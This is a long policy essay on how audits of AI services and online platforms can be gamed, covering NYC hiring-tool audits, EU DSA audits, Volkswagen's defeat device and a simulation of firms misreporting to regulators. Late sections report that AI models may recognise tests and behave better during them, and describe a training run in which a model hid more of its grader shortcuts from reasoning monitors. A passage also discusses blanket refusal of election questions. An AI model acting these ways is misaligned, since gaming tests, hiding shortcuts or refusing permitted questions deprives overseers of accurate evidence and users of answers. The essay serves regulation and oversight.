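Insurers, courts and regulators can respond to a breach only after somebody finds it, and the firm responsible usually holds most of the evidence. In an *audit*, someone other than the firm's responsible staff examines whether the firm met a stated requirement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes this from *auditability*, which depends partly on whether the data, logs and documents an auditor needs exist. These records are often missing because AI developers working on several projects at once tend to treat documentation as optional. A drafter who wants audits therefore has to require firms to keep these records first.

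### The evidence for each kind of rule

Auditing a content rule requires a set of prompts and a labelling guide. Anyone with an account can send the prompts. Reviewers use the guide to classify the outputs, including borderline cases such as a wet T-shirt or a nude in the style of a Renaissance painting.

Even with a guide, reviewers disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Say that two reviewers each look at 1,000 pictures and each mark 50 as forbidden. They agree on 940 of the 1,000, but 920 of those are pictures that neither of them marked. Of the 80 pictures that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 20. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which here is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905:

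kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.37, whether a picture counts as a violation depends heavily on who judges it.

An auditor can take account of consent better than a filter can, because she can upload photographs of adult volunteers whose consent or refusal she has on file and see what the service does with them. She can't test the part of the ban that covers sexual images of children this way, because making such an image is a crime in most countries even for a tester. That part goes unchecked unless a statute authorises particular testers.

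A clean result shows that the tested version rarely produced forbidden output in response to the test prompts. Those prompts may not resemble what real users type, and only the provider knows what they type. Under China's GB/T 45654-2025, the provider can run the test itself, but then the test is not independent.

For a feature requirement, the auditor inspects the running service. She might upload known nudes and check in the logs that the detector examined each one. Finding the detector's code in the company's files isn't enough, because somebody may have switched it off. A clean result shows that the feature was working on the day of the test.

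To check a process duty, an auditor reads the firm's risk assessments and test records and interviews the people who supposedly produced them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a procedure of this type, with questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects and a rubric for scoring the firm's practices and their results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They do not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields. A clean process audit therefore shows that the firm did the required work, but not whether that work made anyone safer.

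An outcome rule needs usage data, which the firm holds, and harm records from somebody else, such as the police, hospitals or a victims' helpline. Two separate lists of the same harm also let an auditor estimate how many cases are missing from both. If a firm has logged 200 victims of fake nudes, a helpline has logged 150, and 60 people appear on both lists, then the firm has recorded 40 per cent of the helpline's cases. If it also records 40 per cent of all victims, the total is

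200 / 0.40 = 500,

of whom 210 are on neither list. This assumes that people who call the helpline are no more likely than other victims to complain to the firm. In practice they probably are, which would make the true total higher. A clean result on an outcome rule comes closest to what the legislature wanted, though it doesn't show that the firm's own efforts kept the harm low.

### New York's bias audits

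New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and agencies may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

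The independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the *impact ratio* for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 imposes a process duty and sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by publishing it.

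In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits of 391 employers as a determined job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

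The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where the students didn't find it. It might also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, since the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the firms that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

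Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because an unpublished audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the study began, though nobody outside the company knows why.

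For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry estimate puts the share using applicant-tracking software, which the law doesn't always cover, at more than 98 per cent. The city kept no public register, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

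Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing demographic data could reverse many of the results. For example, suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 give their sex as male, 400 as female and 200 leave the question blank. It advances 200 of the men and 180 of the women, so the published ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If those who left it blank were 100 men, of whom 60 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 10 advanced, the real ratio would be 0.38/0.52, or about 0.73.

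#### The official reviews

The department relied on complaints to find violations. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them or whether the law covers it.

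New York State's Comptroller examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

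The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. But better inspectors will still face the problem of null compliance unless the law changes. A drafter could avoid it with a clause such as: "Every employer with more than 100 staff in the city must declare each year whether it uses automated hiring tools, describe how it weighs their output, and file any bias audit with the department." An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and an inspector who suspected a false declaration could ask to see the recruiters' instructions.

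### The EU's platform audits

The European Commission designates by name the services that must be audited under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so there is no doubt about which ones are covered. They are platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to all relevant data, and publish the report.

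The first audit reports, on 19 services, came out at the end of 2024. The second round covered 23 services, and the reports on all but two came out in late 2025. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) summarises the auditors' opinions on individual obligations.

| Auditors' opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
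| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 services still received at least one negative opinion. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who work for KPMG, one of the auditors, interpret the change as a measurable improvement in compliance. They may be right, but each column adds to 100 per cent, so the figures leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most disputed ones.

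Auditors found fault most often where the duty was specific. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. By KPMG's count, 43 per cent of the second-round reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health and civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only X had received a negative opinion on these two articles. An auditor can check whether a notice went out on time, but nobody has settled what counts as an adequate assessment of risks to civic debate. Most auditors checked that the platform had a documented procedure and had linked each risk to some measure.

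#### Whose benchmark

Where the law was vague, auditors often used the platform's own definition. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that Ernst & Young's audit of Facebook copied the text of the law as its criteria, adding "management's definition" of unclear terms where Meta had one. The contract between the two companies ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA, for example, tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. An auditor who adopts that definition can confirm that Facebook applies it, but not that it satisfies the law. The reports at least made such definitions public.

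The Big Four accountants did little testing of their own, as far as Holznagel could tell. To check one duty at Facebook, Ernst & Young inspected a submission through the form for reporting illegal content and confirmed that a receipt came back. For YouTube, the firm gave no assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are a main source of the risks that the law targets. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that most of the firms involved come from financial and sustainability auditing. Financial auditors have shared standards to apply. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without such standards, the result depends on which firm does the audit and how it defines the terms.

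Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and thinks some disagreement between them would be healthy. Interpreting the law would make their reports better, but a platform could dismiss any interpretation it disliked as one auditor's opinion. Benchmarks from the Commission would be harder to dismiss. The Commission has published guidelines on protecting minors, which auditors can now use as a benchmark even though they are not binding.

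#### X changes its auditor

Several auditors also declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating, because it might have evidence they had not seen. Ernst & Young skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason. Holznagel found no legal basis for these gaps, which fall where the Commission had reason to suspect a breach.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, took a different view. It judged X's risk management while the Commission was investigating the company, and found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation and moderation systems contributed to risk. X declined to act on those findings, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. Albert asks whether the system has already fallen victim to "audit capture". A platform that chooses and pays its auditor can easily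 switch to a more lenient one, although X was free to change auditors and some other EU audit regimes require rotation to protect independence.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The EU could similarly collect a fee from platforms and assign the auditors itself. The gain would probably be smaller for systemic risk, because a risk assessment doesn't produce a reading that someone can check, as measuring a chimney's emissions does.

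#### The Transparency Database

The DSA also requires platforms to publish regular transparency reports on their moderation and to send the Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. These statements go into a public Transparency Database, so outsiders can compare them with the reports. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci did so in *The DSA's Transparency Database* for the eight largest social networks, using about 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. The annual audits ought to catch such errors, but Zornetta (2026) studied 19 audit reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

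Accurate figures can also give a regulator little information. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2024) counts about 49.4 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU over six months. The 13 types of violation it lists account for 13.7 million, and the other 72 per cent fall under unnamed "other violations". The same report gives a median of 15.3 hours for acting on a notice of illegal content, but this measures only the time to the first action. If a notice covers two posts and Facebook acts on one after 24 hours and the other after seven days, the recorded time is 24 hours.

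### What Ernst & Young checked at Meta

Ernst & Young did a narrower examination for Meta in 2022, outside the DSA, and stated its limits. It examined Meta's moderation figures for Facebook and Instagram for the last quarter of 2021, along with the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep such figures complete and correctly calculated. The figures included prevalence and the numbers of items that Meta acted on, that users appealed, and that Meta restored. In its opinion of 6 May 2022, which opens Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*, the firm concluded that Meta's statements about its figures and controls were fair "in all material respects".

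The opinion gives no assurance about Meta's content policies, or about how Meta identified, labelled and acted on content that broke them. That is a large exclusion, because prevalence depends on labels. Meta reported that hate speech made up 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of views on Facebook. Two people reviewed each sampled view, and a third decided if they disagreed. If a badly worded guide led them all to miss 30 per cent of the hate speech that Meta's policy forbids, a reported 0.025 per cent would correspond to a true figure of

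0.025 / 0.70 ≈ 0.036 per cent.

The reviewers would agree with one another, the controls would work and the calculations would be correct, so Ernst & Young could give the same clean opinion. Meta also published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation, so there was none to examine.

The opinion is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to invent its numbers or leave out a bad week. To enforce a cap on prevalence, a regulator also needs outside reviewers to relabel some of the sampled views without seeing the company's labels. Relabelling views that the company marked as forbidden would show whether its reviewers wrongly flag permitted content. Measuring how much forbidden content they miss would also require relabelling far more of the views marked as permitted.

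### Auditing from the outside

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by how much of a system they can see. Outside researchers usually have *black-box* access, which lets them send inputs and read the outputs. Hired auditors tend to have *grey-box* access, which adds documents and tests under controlled conditions. A company's own staff have *white-box* access to the model's internals and training data. Regulators fall somewhere between grey-box and white-box access.

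Black-box access has real advantages. An outsider needs nobody's permission, and she sees what users see. But she may never come across a rare failure. Say that an image service blocks requests for nudes but overlooks one slang term, which appears in one in 50,000 prompts. If she sends 3,000 typical prompts, the chance that none of them contains the term is

(1 − 1/50,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.94.

If she could read the filter's list of blocked words, she might notice the gap in minutes.

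An auditor with only black-box access can't tell why a system behaved well. A refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, another company that licenses the model without the filter gets none of the protection, and the provider can loosen the filter the day after the audit. The auditor also can't be sure that the service treats her like other users. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an online service can detect an auditor's account more easily than a car can detect a laboratory. Black-box access is almost useless for checking process duties, because answers to prompts can't show whether the firm carried out a risk assessment.

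Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that Local Law 144's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the inner workings, and the law places no duty on those vendors. A drafter could forbid employers to use a tool unless its vendor has agreed by contract to give the employer's auditor access to it.

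### The case for confidentiality

Firms have several reasons to limit auditors' access. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that AI companies have become more secretive about their data and model designs as competition has grown. If a list of blocked words leaked, users would also learn which words still work. Users' prompts and pictures are private, and an auditor's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit.

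Most of these are reasons to limit who sees the evidence, and a law can do that while still allowing inspection. The DSA lets platforms remove sensitive information from the public version of an audit report, but the auditor must have access to all relevant data. The regulator should receive the full version, so that someone outside the firm can judge whether the cuts were justified. For model internals and private pictures, an auditor can work on the firm's own computers and take away only the results. The EU has also adopted rules under which approved researchers can apply for data that platforms do not publish.

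Lawsuits are harder to deal with, because a firm that publishes a fault it has found may have to pay damages. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers who publish their audits under a local law. A legislature could bar the use of a published audit as evidence against the employer for, say, six months, if the employer fixes the fault in that time. Employers would publish more bad results, but applicants the faulty tool had already rejected would lose some of their best evidence.

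| Kind of rule | Main evidence | Cost of checking | Typical error | What a clean result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content rule | Prompts, outputs and a labelling guide | Low for common violations, but rises steeply for rare ones | The prompts differ from real use, or reviewers disagree about the labels | That real users get the same results, and that nobody is harmed |
| System rule: feature requirement | Inspection of the running service and its logs | Low once the inspector has access | The inspector sees a setting that the firm later changes | That the feature prevents harm |
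| System rule: process duty | Documents, interviews and test records | High, since skilled staff must study each system | The auditor accepts good paperwork, or the firm's own definition of enough | That the work made the system safer |
| Outcome rule | Usage data from the firm and harm records from others | High at first, then lower if reporting is routine | Victims never report the harm, or the firm mislabels it | That the firm caused the result, and that rare disasters are unlikely |

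## How firms comply without becoming safer

A firm can pass an audit honestly and still cause harm. Firms can also pass by cheating, and many that don't go that far still put their effort into whatever the auditor measures. In a well-documented case of cheating from product law, Volkswagen spent at least six years selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test.

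### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs, a car may emit. They tested car models in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and the car had to follow a fixed speed profile. The main profile lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 miles per hour. It is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this also lets an engine programmer know exactly what a test looks like.

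Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how engine software detected emissions tests by studying the code in engine computers and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. When the engine started, the software chose the clean test settings if the temperatures and air pressure fell within broad limits, which they nearly always did. It then compared the distance travelled over time with up to seven pairs of curves, each marking the most and least distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known test. Once the car's distance had fallen outside every pair, the car could not be running any of those tests, and the software switched to its road settings. The documents called the test mode the "acoustic condition", which suggested that it had to do with engine noise.

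Volkswagen's detector could be inaccurate as long as it didn't mistake a test for ordinary driving, because that mistake could have lost the company its permission to sell the car. If it mistook a shopping trip for a test, the car just ran cleaner than usual for a few minutes.

Volkswagen had a practical reason to cheat. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000.

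Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406 of them. They also found a cruder one in the Fiat 500X, which cut back one of its emissions controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test of the time took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, which may be literally true, since a timer can switch off controls after a test would have ended without detecting whether one took place.

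### How a road test exposed them

The discovery was partly an accident, because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It expected to find the proof in cars built for the stricter American market. The council paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). In spring 2013 the university's engineers drove two Volkswagens and a BMW around California with measuring equipment on board. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results.

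In the state's laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of 0.044. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

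A gap like that doesn't prove fraud, since hills and heavy traffic also raise emissions. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university had submitted its report, Volkswagen's engineers finally admitted to the California regulator that they had used a defeat device.

Regulators applied the emissions limit to a laboratory result, which made it a rule about the system even though it looked like an outcome rule. An EU working group was already preparing a road test when ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads as well as the laboratory test. The route varies, so software has no fixed profile to match. Road results are less precise, because they depend on weather, hills and traffic. To allow for this, the EU at first let diesels emit 2.1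 times the laboratory limit on the road.

Although that allowance looked generous on paper, the rules still became much stricter in practice. After the scandal the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan.

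The United States moved more slowly. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find defeat devices (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015). But when West Virginia University (2017) published another road study, which found emissions 3 to 20 times the standard, the country still had no road-test standard for light vehicles.

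### Rewording and refusal

A provider subject to a content rule knows the rule's wording, much as Volkswagen knew the speed profile of the emissions test. The easiest way to comply is to filter for the banned words. In one documented case, Grok refused requests for bikinis but kept putting women in leotards, though the rule was X's own. An inspector can test for this by phrasing the same request in several ways. If a service refuses 98 of 100 requests that use the statute's word but only 20 of 100 that describe the same garment in other words, its filter is matching the word and still allowing most of the harm.

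The other easy way to comply is to refuse all questions on a subject. In March 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about that year's elections, and users who asked about the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump were advised to try Google Search. Google presented this as a precaution, and it probably prevented some false answers, but it also withheld correct ones. Users who still want an answer may go to a service with weaker safeguards. A law that fined providers for election falsehoods would give all of them a reason to impose similar restrictions.

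Inspectors can detect blanket refusal by measuring how often a model refuses harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, such as the date of an election. China's cap on refusals uses this measure, though an inspector should also read the answers to check for bland ones.

### Paperwork

American law requires a carmaker to describe and justify, in its application for approval, any device that makes the emissions controls less effective in normal driving. The California regulator, CARB (2015), wrote to Volkswagen in November that its applications for its three-litre diesels had neither described nor justified such devices. The cars had still been approved, because officials can't notice an omitted device by reading the application.

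Still, the disclosure duty proved useful once somebody had tested the cars. California could argue that its approval did not cover any car with an undisclosed device, and that selling such a car was therefore illegal however much it polluted. An AI law could impose a similar duty by requiring providers to list every condition under which they weaken or switch off a safeguard. Leaving a condition off the list would then break the law, and that would be much easier to prove than harm.

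Firms usually game paperwork requirements without lying. A firm can write a competent risk assessment and then ship the product it was going to ship anyway, or adopt every measure in a safe-harbour code and ignore a danger the code left out. An inspector could pick ten risks from the file and ask for evidence of what the firm did about each, such as a software change, a delayed launch or an abandoned feature. If a firm has assessed twenty products and changed none of them, the assessments probably don't affect its decisions. The inspector could also check document histories, which may show that a year of "continuous" monitoring notes was written the week before the audit.

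### Definitions and denominators

When a regulator measures outcomes in real use, a firm cannot pass by detecting a test, but it can dispute or adjust what counts. Most manufacturers whose diesels failed the European road tests argued that the law allowed their cars to cut back emissions controls, rather than denying that the cars did so. Some exemptions are legitimate, such as when full controls would damage the engine, but a manufacturer that interprets "damage" broadly enough can exempt most ordinary driving.

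Few AI laws yet cap observed harm, so the clearest case of an altered denominator comes from public services. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The services classified the calls themselves, and the share they called life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Suppose that a service gets 200 such calls and reaches 130 in time:

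130 / 200 = 65 per cent.

If it reclassifies 30 of the late calls as less urgent, the figure becomes

130 / 170 ≈ 76 per cent,

and the service meets the target without reaching anyone sooner. A platform could do the same with a prevalence cap by narrowing its definition of a forbidden image, or by counting automatically played previews as views.

Some ambulance services also altered the recorded times, which showed up as a cluster of responses just under eight minutes and very few just over. An inspector can check any threshold for the same pattern. A changed definition shows up as a jump in the number of cases or in the denominator on the day of the change. A statute can expose this effect by requiring the firm to report under both the old and new definitions for a year.

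### Burnat and Davidson's simulation

Regulators that monitor a firm for years face a further problem, because the firm learns how and when they check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a rate to a regulator in 12 rounds. These rounds would span six years if the firm reported every six months, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. A higher rate makes the firm look better. It could be, for example, the share of complaints that a platform resolves correctly. The true rate drifts a little at random from round to round.

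The simulated firm uses one of five reporting strategies:

- *Delay*: it reports the true rate from two rounds earlier, which hides recent bad news.
- *Drift*: it always adds 5 percentage points to the truth.
- *Cherry-pick*: it makes five estimates, as if under five defensible definitions, and reports the highest.
- *Attrition*: when the true rate is below 40 per cent, it bases its report on 100 people instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points.
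- *Off-audit drift*: it reports honestly in the rounds it knows the regulator will audit and adds 5 points in all the others.

In an audited round, the regulator compares the report with the truth and flags a misstatement if

|reported − true| > e + 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n),

where p is the reported rate, n the sample size and e the allowed error. The square-root term allows for chance, since an honest estimate from a small sample can be well off. Suppose a platform reports 30 per cent when the truth is 25 per cent, and e is zero. The misstatement is 0.05. With n = 1,000 the limit is

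1.96·√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028,

so the regulator catches it. With n = 100 the limit is

1.96·√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.090,

and the same misstatement passes. The firm has escaped by collecting less evidence. A generous e has a similar effect, because with e = 0.05 this misstatement passes at any sample size.

Burnat and Davidson tested each strategy against five audit policies. The table gives the average round of first detection over 30 runs. Rounds are numbered 0 to 11, and a run without detection counts as 12.

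| Strategy | One audit, in round 5 | Every third round | Four random rounds, announced in advance | Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | Rounds 4 and 8, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
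| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

(For attrition, the true rate starts at 30 per cent, so that the strategy is active throughout. For the others it starts at 50 per cent.)

#### Minimum samples

Only the minimum sample size rule detected attrition, and it did so at the first audit. The rule also flags an honest platform that has only 100 complaints to report, so a drafter needs to exempt small firms and include a way to tell them from large firms that leave people out.

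The right minimum depends on the misstatement d that the regulator wants to catch. With e = 0, the formula rearranges to

n > 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a reported rate of 30 per cent, catching a 5-percentage-point misstatement takes a sample of at least 323, and catching a 1-point misstatement takes about 8,070.

#### Escalation

Against constant drift, escalation works by limiting how long misreporting goes unaudited. The first audit doesn't come until round 4, but the regulator then audits every remaining round. This leaves four rounds unaudited, compared with eight when the regulator audits every third round, but it takes eight audits instead of four.

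Escalation did not help against attrition. The suspicious gap triggered the extra audits, but each one applied the same test to the same sample, which was too small to reveal the misstatement.

#### Secret schedules

Off-audit drift beat every policy because the firm knew which rounds would be audited and reported honestly in those. Burnat and Davidson then kept the dates of the random audits secret and tested two strategies a firm could use without them. The regulator caught the firm in all 30 runs of each strategy, on average in round 1.3 when it always inflated its figures and in round 2.1 when it guessed the dates.

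Secrecy works less well against a firm that lies rarely. If the regulator audits four of the 12 rounds at random, a firm that inflates one report has about a 67 per cent (8/12) chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 25 per cent with three inflated reports and 3 per cent with six.

#### False alarms and limits

Repeated audits also flag honest firms by mistake. When the simulated firm reported an honest estimate from a sample of 1,000, each audit flagged it about 5 per cent of the time. Over four audits, the chance of at least one false alarm was 17 to 20 per cent, depending on the schedule. A stricter threshold cut this to at most 6.5 per cent, but when audits took place every third round, it delayed detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

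Burnat and Davidson's simulation uses no platform's data, and they chose some settings because those settings let the strategies work, so the results don't show how often real firms misreport. The simulated firms earn no profits, pay no fines and don't change their behavior after being caught, and the regulator knows the true rate. The findings that hold despite these simplifications follow mostly from arithmetic. Firms benefit from small samples when a test is lenient toward them, and a published audit schedule protects firms that misreport between audits.

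### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognize emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anybody intending it. Its training text can include published test questions and descriptions of how researchers run evaluations, and many test prompts look artificial, with tidy scenarios and unusually easy opportunities to misbehave. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. Developers now check for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, includes an assessment of "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

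The effect on a violation rate can be large. Suppose that a model gives forbidden answers to 0.1 per cent of risky prompts when it recognises a test and to 2 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of test prompts and mistakes 5 per cent of real ones for tests, then

rate in the test = 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48 per cent,

rate in real use = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9 per cent.

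The test understates the problem by a factor of four, even though nobody has cheated. A larger test would give a more precise result but would not correct this error.

An inspector can check whether a model recognises tests by preparing two versions of each request, one in the style of a standard test and one written like a real user's message. If the violation rate is clearly higher for the realistic version, the standard test makes the model look safer than it is. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

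Contag and colleagues exposed Volkswagen's curves by searching the code for a particular block of logic. That method helps much less with a language model, whose ability to recognise a test is spread over billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. A law that forbids providers to *program* a system to detect tests would therefore miss the problem. American emissions law offers a better approach because it defines a defeat device by its effect in normal use. An equivalent clause might read: "A provider may not offer a system whose safeguards are materially less effective in ordinary use than in the tests it relies on to show compliance." The regulator would have to prove a difference in behaviour, but not that anyone had planned it.

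### Penalising what a model admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a shortcut that satisfies the model's automatic grader without doing the task. Developers may be tempted to penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

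Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report, which found that words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

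If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed 11 of the first 100 and would miss 46 of the 126. But a regulator that counted open mentions would have recorded an improvement.

A statute saying that a system's reasoning "must not contain plans to deceive" would push providers to train the system not to write such plans down, which would destroy the best evidence an auditor has. Facebook's propaganda tool posed the same problem for a cap on removal times, because in both cases a firm scores worse when it finds or reveals more. A drafter who wants to rely on written reasoning should forbid providers to train against it and should have auditors independently check the model's finished work for shortcuts. If they find many more than the reasoning mentions, the reasoning is no longer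 useful evidence.

### Countermeasures and their costs

No single check catches everything, and several of them get in each other's way.

| Countermeasure | Works against | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, secret test prompts | Filters for particular words; training on the test bank | Models that recognise tests in general | New questions for each round, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
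| A cap on refusing permitted requests | Blanket refusal | Bland or useless answers | A second question bank, and some more forbidden outputs |
| Measurement in real use | Test recognition, by cars or models | Changed definitions | Noisier results, and access to private data |
| Tracing assessed risks to product changes | Paperwork | Firms that make token changes | Skilled inspectors' time |
| Definitions fixed in law, with raw counts published | Altered definitions and denominators | False raw data | Slower correction of a bad definition |
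| A minimum sample size | Attrition | Lies between audits | Trouble for honest small firms |
| Escalation after a suspicious gap | Constant inflation | Thin evidence; honesty timed to a known schedule | More audits, some of them of honest firms |
| Secret audit dates | Honesty timed to the audit | A single false report | Firms must keep records ready all year |

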